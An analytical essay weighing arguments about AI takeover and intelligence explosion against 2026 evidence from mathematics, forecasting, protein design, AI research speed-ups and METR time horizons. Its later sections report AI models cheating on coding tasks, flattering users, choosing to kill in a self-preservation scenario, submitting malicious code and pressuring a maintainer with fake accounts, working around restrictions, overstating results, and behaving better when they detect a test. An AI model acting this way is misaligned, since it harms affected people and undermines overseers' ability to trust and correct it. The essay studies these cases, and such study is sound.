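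Three months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had a complete proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 25 years to read as a full-time job at one line every ten seconds. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked every step. The two communities still look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof.

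All this is what Kelly's argument predicts, at least about the order in which fields should be mastered. It fits less well with the view that returns to intelligence diminish quickly everywhere, since very clever people had failed to solve these problems for decades or centuries.

### Forecasting events

People who forecast elections or petrol prices can't run experiments, but they can read what others have found, and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has been comparing AI systems with its best human forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots.

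Metaculus scores the two teams against each other with a logarithm. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the humans gave it. A score of zero is a tie. The bots averaged these scores:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
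| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the right answer a probability about 18% lower than the humans did, for example 57% instead of 70%. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time, so this was a tie. The professionals still did better individually. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

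The bots' improvement is some evidence against a simple version of Kelly's prediction. Real events settle every one of these questions, yet AI went from far behind human forecasters to level with them in about a year. But forecasters need to make good use of information that is already public rather than run new experiments, and language models read quickly.

Does the tie mean that people had already reached the limit of what anyone can foresee? A worked example helps here. Suppose the professionals give an event a 70% chance, and a better thinker could see from the same news that its chance is really 95%. That thinker would beat them by about 20 points on average:

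100 × [0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30)] ≈ 20

Suppose that 70% is the best forecast anyone could make from the news, and that an amateur says 60%. Even a perfect forecaster would beat the amateur by only about 2 points. So once forecasters stop making large mistakes, nobody can beat them by much unless the news contains a lot that they have missed. A machine with the foresight that people fear would lead the professionals by about the 20 points that the professionals once led by. The team of the best bots was far from that.

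This doesn't prove there is a ceiling, because models and professionals could score about the same while both are far from the best possible forecast, and one may be improving much faster than the other. If professionals are close to the best possible forecast, the gap should stay near zero while the models get better at other tasks. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from luck, which fits a ceiling, but two seasons are very little evidence. Enlarging the team to all 274 bots didn't help either. It scored −12.08, presumably because most of the bots were worse than the top ten.

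The bots might also have tied because they copy market prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar tie on a different test, against people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, the company that employs many of these forecasters, disputed it in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also says it hasn't found language models equal to its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its complaint about copying is reasonable. A bot that repeats the market's price can tie with people who are about as good as the market, so such a tie doesn't show whether the bot could do better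 on its own.

Good Judgment adds that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. This matters for the risk argument because an AI planning to take over would have to foresee how governments and companies respond over months or years. If small errors grow with time, as they do in chaotic systems, a tie on three-month forecasts is weak evidence about how three-year forecasts would compare.

### Protein design

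Many drugs start as proteins that stick to a chosen target, because such a protein can block a virus or switch off an overactive part of the immune system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins of this kind by reasoning and writing code, a job previously done by specialised biology models.

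A protein company called Onava made and tested the designs for OpenAI, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports the results. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and aren't directly comparable.

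The second round was easier because it started from proteins that already worked. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still bound the target.

Nobody could have said beforehand which 35 of the 322 would work, or there would have been no reason to make the other 287. So the laboratory was still necessary. But the hit rate determines how much of it. If each design works with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

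n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, a laboratory must test about 26 designs at a hit rate of 10.9%, 15 at 19%, and only 3 at 70%. Better thinking can therefore eliminate most of the tests. It saves much less time, because a laboratory can test 26 designs side by side about as quickly as 3, and someone would have to make the protein once even if the design were perfect.

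This example gives both sides some support. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to run many tests at once, as OpenAI and Onava did. Kelly would point out that they still had to run the tests, and that binding to a target in a dish is only the first step for a drug. It must then be tested in animals and patients, where each test takes months or years and a failure may not reveal what went wrong.

A newer internal OpenAI model met the requirements on 43.7% of designs in MotifBench, a computer test, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. The improvement may not carry over to the laboratory. If the internal model's hit rate there is still around 11%, better thinking will not have produced better proteins.

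### AI research

AI research is unusual because its experiments run on computers. A small experiment can take minutes, while training a leading model takes months and many chips. AI research also matters more to this debate than the other fields do, since the intelligence explosion depends on it.

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* covers tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users. Most of these tasks are routine, so an agent that completes half of them can save a researcher a lot of time without necessarily having any ideas.

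In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can come up with new ideas. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which had already seen the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

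This result doesn't fit the ordering very well. The models did badly even though they had fast experiments and a clear score, so a critic of thinkism can't blame slow experiments. The models lacked a good idea, or the judgement to recognise one. But the result also counts against the expectation that models that are superb at mathematics would be equally good at improving themselves.

Evidence from inside the companies conflicts. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found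 most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in the same month, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. By the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

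The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. A model can get better at tasks with clear answers without a similar change in a broader index. But Google DeepMind's October report is at least a reason not to assume that progress speeds up when AI writes most of the code. If it doesn't speed up, then writing code wasn't what held progress back.

Computing power is the obvious suspect. A company could have a million AI researchers with brilliant ideas and only enough chips to test a few of them. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that thinking, T, and computing power for experiments, C, matter equally, and that progress is

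(½C^r + ½T^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each, then multiply the thinking by 100 and leave the chips alone. If σ is 2, progress becomes about 30 times as fast. If σ is ½, it becomes not quite twice as fast, and no amount of extra thinking could do better than twice. That second case is Amdahl's law again, for a project that spends half its time on thinking.

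Much therefore depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model puts σ above 1, which means that thinking and computing power are substitutes and more thinkers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their other model accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems, which makes a full-size experiment more expensive every year. It puts σ below 1, which means that the two inputs are complements and the shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

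The choice between the two models depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. This is a question about AI rather than economics, and ten years of data from four companies can't settle it. A very good researcher might learn more from small experiments than today's researchers do, in which case the history of human research would be a poor guide anyway.

### Factories and offices

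In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot but would be unacceptable from a human worker. If the robot handled two parts a minute, it would fail on about five an hour, and someone would have to stay nearby to deal with them.

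Robots improve more slowly than AI systems that do mathematics, partly because practice takes time and parts break. A packing robot can detect immediately that it has dropped something, but a company that reorganises its work around AI may wait a year to find out whether the change made money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%, while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

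The survey measures what companies do with AI rather than what AI can do, so it is evidence more about institutions than about thinking. Luuk gives a reason institutions might hold back a fast thinker more than a slow one. In the digital version of his simulation, a very intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When 10 of its 100 possible discoveries needed someone's authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, though this applies only if the agent waits for authorisation. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on useless ideas, so waiting made less difference to it.

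### Slow experiments or slow feedback

The record so far fits Kelly's prediction fairly well, with AI research as the main exception. But the need for experiments is not the only difference between medicine and mathematics. A computer can check a proof automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts in training and learn from each. Models can also learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics. Either of these could explain why AI is so good at mathematics, even if the need for experiments made no difference.

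Mukunda, who stresses fast and clear feedback, also mentions plentiful training data and counts weather forecasting among AI's successes. The way to separate the explanations is to look for tasks that have one of these features without the others:

| Task | Needs new experiments | Feedback | AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | No | Fast and clear | Solved problems that were open for over a century |
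| Writing prose | No | Slow and vague | "AI slop", in Mukunda's judgement |
| Forecasting the weather | No, but needs constant measurement | Daily and clear | Changed the field |
| Forecasting the news | No | Clear, after weeks or months | Level with professionals |
| Designing binding proteins | Yes | Clear, after a laboratory test | 11% of new designs bound |
| Inventing a training method | Yes, on computers | Fast and clear | At most 15% of the human method's gain |

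AI's record in prose and weather forecasting suggests that slow feedback holds it back more than the need for contact with the physical world does. Writers need no laboratory, so if experiments were the only bottleneck, AI should have become a great novelist at about the time it became a great mathematician, but it did not. The weather is as physical as a cancer cell, yet AI forecasts it well because satellites and weather stations already collect the measurements and every forecast can be checked within days. Experiments on patients are an especially slow form of feedback.

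The amount of training data is harder to separate from the rest. One way is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best AI system scored 6 out of 10 on such problems from a project called First Proof, still short of what top mathematicians can do. A model can't have memorised a proof that was never public, so the system wasn't just repeating what it had read. The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof nobody had to memorise. The models did learn their techniques from the written record, though, and they might do much worse in a field where people have written little down.

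First Proof ran a new round in October, and its design is a good model for this sort of test. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems each got one attempt per problem, with no help, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Experts in other fields could copy this. Biologists, for instance, could ask a model to predict results they haven't published yet.

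Neither explanation fits the last row of the table. Both predict that AI should do well at inventing a training method, because the work offers fast feedback and there are many thousands of machine learning papers to learn from. The difference may be due to budget, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes while Epoch AI's models had thousands. OpenAI also used a stronger model that it hasn't released. Or perhaps a good training method is harder to recognise than a correct proof, since a small improvement on one model may be luck or may disappear on a larger one.

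If slow feedback is the real obstacle, Kelly's argument still holds for drug development and particle physics, but it is weaker for hacking and fraud, where an attacker soon learns whether a trick has worked.

### Results that would change the picture

Fundamental physics may be the cleanest test, because it resembles mathematics in almost every way except that it needs measurements. Mukunda quotes Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that a second-rate physicist could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, but that it had since become very difficult for a first-rate physicist to do even second-rate work. As Amodei says, physicists are now short of data, not theories. If an AI found a theory that explained the existing measurements and correctly predicted the result of a new experiment, then thinking was the bottleneck, and both Kelly and Amodei were too pessimistic. If AI keeps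 solving famous problems in mathematics for several years but contributes nothing of the kind to physics, that would strongly support Kelly.

Protein design offers a quicker test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently clever AI would need very little trial and error, so they should expect hit rates for entirely new proteins to climb from around 10% towards 100% as general-purpose models improve. They should also expect success rates to rise similarly at the later stages of drug development, where most drugs fail. If the hit rate stays between 10% and 20% over several generations of models that are clearly getting smarter in other ways, their guess about how little testing is needed will look much less plausible. A high hit rate on binding alone wouldn't refute Kelly, who accepts that computers can pick out promising experiments.

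If a team of forecasting bots beat the professionals by 10 or 20 points, preferably on questions a year or more ahead and without access to market prices, that would show that the news contains much more predictive information than people get from it. Several more years of ties between bots and professionals, while the models keep improving at everything else, would suggest that it doesn't.

The ideal experiment for AI research would be to give a company many more AI researchers and no more chips. No company will do this deliberately, but a chip shortage might produce something close to it. If progress still sped up, thinking could replace computing power, and an intelligence explosion would be easier than the sceptics believe. If the new researchers spent most of their time waiting for computing power, then σ is low, and the explosion would have to wait for more data centres.

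## How the predictions of both sides have fared

Those tests lie in the future, but many of the claims both sides have made about AI can already be checked. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". The sceptics' essays deserve the same scrutiny, because they contain many flat statements about what machines can't do, and several of these have proved wrong.

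### What the sceptics wrote from 2017 to 2019

The statements below come from Brooks's 2017 essay, Kelly's 2017 essay on The Technium, and Pinker's 2019 essay. Most describe the AI of the time and were true or nearly true then. "Overtaken" means AI has since done what the statement ruled out, "standing" means the statement is still true, and "undecided" means the evidence is mixed.

| Writer | Statement | Late 2026 |
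|---|---|---|
| Brooks | No program understands a page of code as well as a student one month into a first class | Overtaken |
| Brooks | Each new kind of problem needs its own training data and a custom learning structure | Overtaken |
| Brooks | No law makes AI improve exponentially | Undecided |
| Brooks | Annoying and belligerent machines will come long before murderous ones | Standing |
| Kelly | No measure shows AI improving exponentially | Overtaken |
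| Kelly | No AI will be general-purpose | Undecided |
| Kelly | No single AI will beat us at everything we do | Standing |
| Pinker | AI does no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning | Overtaken |
| Pinker | AI succeeds only where success has an immediate and precise measure | Undecided |
| Pinker | No program has made a move to take over the lab | Standing |

Pinker's claim about reasoning has held up worst, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists almost entirely of reasoning. But he made that claim in a list of conditions that AI needed to succeed. The condition about measurement has held up much better, because AI still does best where someone can check its answers quickly.

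Whether Kelly's prediction about general-purpose AI has held up depends on what counts as general-purpose. Most people would call current models general, since the same models write code, prove theorems and design proteins. But Kelly meant a machine that beats specialists at their own jobs, and GPT-6.2 still needed specialised models to help it design proteins.

Brooks's point about exponential laws is still undecided. He explains that Moore's law lasted for fifty years because a chip only has to distinguish a charge from no charge. Engineers could keep halving the number of electrons without changing the answer, until so few were left that quantum effects took over. He saw no comparable process driving AI. There is now a trend in AI, but nobody has found a mechanism that would guarantee that it continues.

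Some of the sceptics' best points were never predictions, so no result can disprove them. There is still no obvious way to rank two minds with different strengths. When people hear that a machine has done one thing, they still assume that it can do the next. And Pinker is right that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", whatever machines turn out to want.

The failed statements matter where a conclusion depended on them. Brooks used the comparison with a first-month student to argue that AI was a long way from writing better AI than people can, and the premise of that argument is no longer true. Pinker gave the limits of current programs as one of his reasons for doubting a sudden takeover. That reason no longer holds, but he has others, such as an AI's dependence on people to build its processors.

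### METR's measure of task length

Kelly reported that every AI expert he asked agreed there was no metric for intelligence. He found "zero evidence" of exponential improvement, "no matter how you measure it". In March 2025 METR published a measure that does show exponential improvement, based on how long tasks take people.

METR has people complete a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the people earned extra for speed or success, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones' times as the length of the task. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The chance of success on a task of length t is roughly

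1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. With that value, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than half a minute. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a company can hand over two hours of anyone's work without checking the result.

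GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or 40 hours. The increase from two seconds is about 16 doublings in under eight years. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. Kelly had written that AIs weren't getting twice as smart "every 3 years, or even every 10 years".

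It is less clear that intelligence itself is growing exponentially. In the formula, every doubling of the horizon shifts the curve by the same amount. If each doubling of a task's length makes it one step harder, then an exponentially growing horizon means that ability rises steadily, one step per doubling, which is close to what Kurzweil told Kelly in 2017. Kelly was wrong that no measure would show exponential growth, but he may have been right about the underlying ability.

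Tenfold increases in task length are not equally hard for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR changed its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of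 14 of its 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

All this applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers, and an exponential trend in debugging doesn't show that there is one in judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tests that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

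### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. Each says that something will happen by a given year, won't happen before a given year, or won't happen in his lifetime. He promised to score them every January until 2050, just after he turns 95. Few people on either side of this debate have made their predictions so easy to check.

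In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that he was a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and he doesn't think language models qualify. He was most surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached 582 launches by the end of the next eight, growth of 38% a year.

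The rocket is an exception to his view that complicated hardware spreads slowly. SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches, so it didn't have to wait for other customers to adopt the rocket. An AI that controlled its own factories wouldn't have to wait for customers either, but it would first have to acquire the factories.

Rodney Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. ChatGPT became famous in time, and the key paper dates from 2017. It was a good guess, but he scores it generously, because he had predicted something "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep learning, as his own scorecard explains a few pages earlier.

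In July 2026, Brooks dropped the long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and judged seven predictions before their deadlines, leaving 19 open. Two of the seven concern robots. He is now certain that before 2028 no robot on the market will help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none will carry packages from a van into a house.

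Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if something happens sooner than he said. This makes them a fair test of the claim that AI will transform the physical world quickly, and they have mostly held up so far, but they don't test whether he is too optimistic. For example, he now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong".

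Whether a prediction has failed can also depend on how its terms are defined. Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks doesn't count this as truly driverless, because staff can give the cars instructions remotely and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open. For a different prediction, about services in 50 cities by 2028, he relaxed the definition to include Waymo and still expects to be right. Under the looser definition, the 2032 prediction might already have failed.

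The bigger gap is that his 2018 table on AI covers robot hands, cluttered houses and a machine as faithful as a dog, but not writing software or proving theorems. A good record on robots is evidence that the physical world slows AI down, but it gives little reason to trust him about the areas where AI has moved fastest.

In August 2026, Brooks generalised from this record in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argued that research ideas take ten to twenty years to mature, software typically takes at least twenty to spread, and a technology needs more than fifty years of use at scale to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and compared the reader to someone waiting for Jesus to return. History is a good reason to expect slow change, but the reader had asked about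 evidence that could show a change in the pattern, and Brooks gave the kind of answer he dislikes getting from believers in AI.

### Forecasts by people who worry about AI

Yudkowsky's earliest dated forecasts failed badly. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he thought his small institute might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Ben Garfinkel collected both forecasts in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

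Yudkowsky's guess about when nanotechnology would arrive is already off by 16 years. That doesn't show that nanotechnology is impossible, and it may be unfair to judge him by something he wrote at 20, but his current work still relies on his sense of how quickly a superintelligence could develop it. Barnett and colleagues add that neither he nor Soares anticipated language models or predicted that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly. Brooks says he didn't foresee language models either.

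Pinker argues more broadly that events keep refuting dark predictions about technology. Two of his examples, "1984" and "2001", are the titles of novels. A better example is a warning that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave Pinker's class of graduate students in 1976. Weizenbaum told them not to work on speech recognition because, he said, its only conceivable use was government surveillance.

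More recent forecasts are narrower, and people have been able to check them within months. These forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was under two and a half hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. A model passed eight hours about six months later.

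Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, she retracted the prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She noted that METR's estimate for the model was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because it had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, which left little to test it on. With a few weeks of the year left, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week suggests that the true figure lies between her two guesses, though METR has since changed its tasks.

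Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a meaningful measure. A month-long software project often consists of shorter tasks that several people can do at once. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. If it did work, extrapolating the trend would underestimate what AI could do.

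"AI 2027", the forecast that Pinker ridiculed, has had mixed results. In the summer of 2025 it looked too fast. One commenter in the thread started by tdo pointed out that, for the forecast to hold, a model had to score 85% on a coding test by the end of the month, when the best model had 75%. Another thought the forecast's accelerating curve was strongly contradicted by GPT-5's short 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. By November 2026 the forecast looked too slow, at least on the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the doubling of the rate of progress that METR found at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the forecast. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR stresses that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

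These forecasts are good evidence that people who worry about AI will make claims that can be proven wrong. But they are weak evidence for the claims that matter most to the argument, since someone can be right about how fast AI learns to program and still be wrong about whether it could defeat humanity.

### Alien drives or human drives

The dispute over models' drives is harder to settle. Besides blackmail and antisemitism, Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of "alien drives" a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, one that flattered its users after an update, and several that, in an invented scenario, chose to kill someone to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things.

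The labels "human" and "alien" are too loose to test. People have done almost every bad thing, so "human" fits nearly any misbehaviour, and "alien" fits nearly anything a developer didn't intend. To be testable, each theory has to rule something out. If models absorbed human motives from human writing, then things that restrain people, such as learning that a victim is real, should usually restrain models too. If training gave them some other goal, a model might fully understand the objection to what it is doing and carry on.

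An incident in July 2026 allows a rough comparison. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said attacking would be harmful.

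This is slight evidence for alien drives. But people also do things they would condemn if asked, especially when they have a job to finish, and a model may not treat what a tester tells it as true.

The result counts more heavily against two of the sceptics' older arguments, because this model seems, on a small scale, to have understood the harm and attacked anyway. Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it caused, and Pinker wrote that choosing well between conflicting goals "is intelligence".

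Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so models try to finish them, and this duller explanation covers many of these cases. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Barnett and colleagues can claim this as a success, because they argue that "you do get what you train for", just as a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably grow up to condemn it. Yudkowsky and Soares can claim it too, because they distinguish what developers imagine they are asking for from what they actually train an AI to do, and nobody at Anthropic was trying to produce a model that ignores restrictions.

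The two theories differ more clearly about what happens after developers fix a problem. Barnett and colleagues expect repeated fixes to make AI safer, as they did for cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fixes to work while an AI is weak and to fail once it is strong enough to win. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that someone was testing them.

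Researchers could separate these two changes by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Suppose a newer model mentions a test in half of all runs and attacks in 10% of runs overall. If the attack rate is 10% in both halves, detecting the test makes no difference, and the fix has probably worked. If the rate is 2% in the runs that mention a test and 18% in the others, much of the model's good behaviour depends on detecting the test. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can detect a possible test without mentioning it, but it would be much more informative than debating whether blackmail is a human behaviour.

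### Forecasts that come due by 2029

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, it will be hard to say how wrong he was, because "high" could mean 20% or 80%.

Ege Erdil co-wrote the 2025 attack on Yudkowsky and Soares. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. He clearly doesn't think the idea is magic, though he expects most of the change to take much longer than Christiano fears.

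Even a numerical forecast can be hard to refute. Erdil gave an 80% chance of no explosion before 2029. If none happens, the result will only slightly favour a sceptic who gave 99% over him.

Forecasts of intermediate steps would test Erdil and Christiano much sooner. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon, for example, looked wrong in less than two months. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away, so readers can check that by November 2027. Erdil and Christiano could each forecast METR's time horizon for that date and how much faster AI research will be going.
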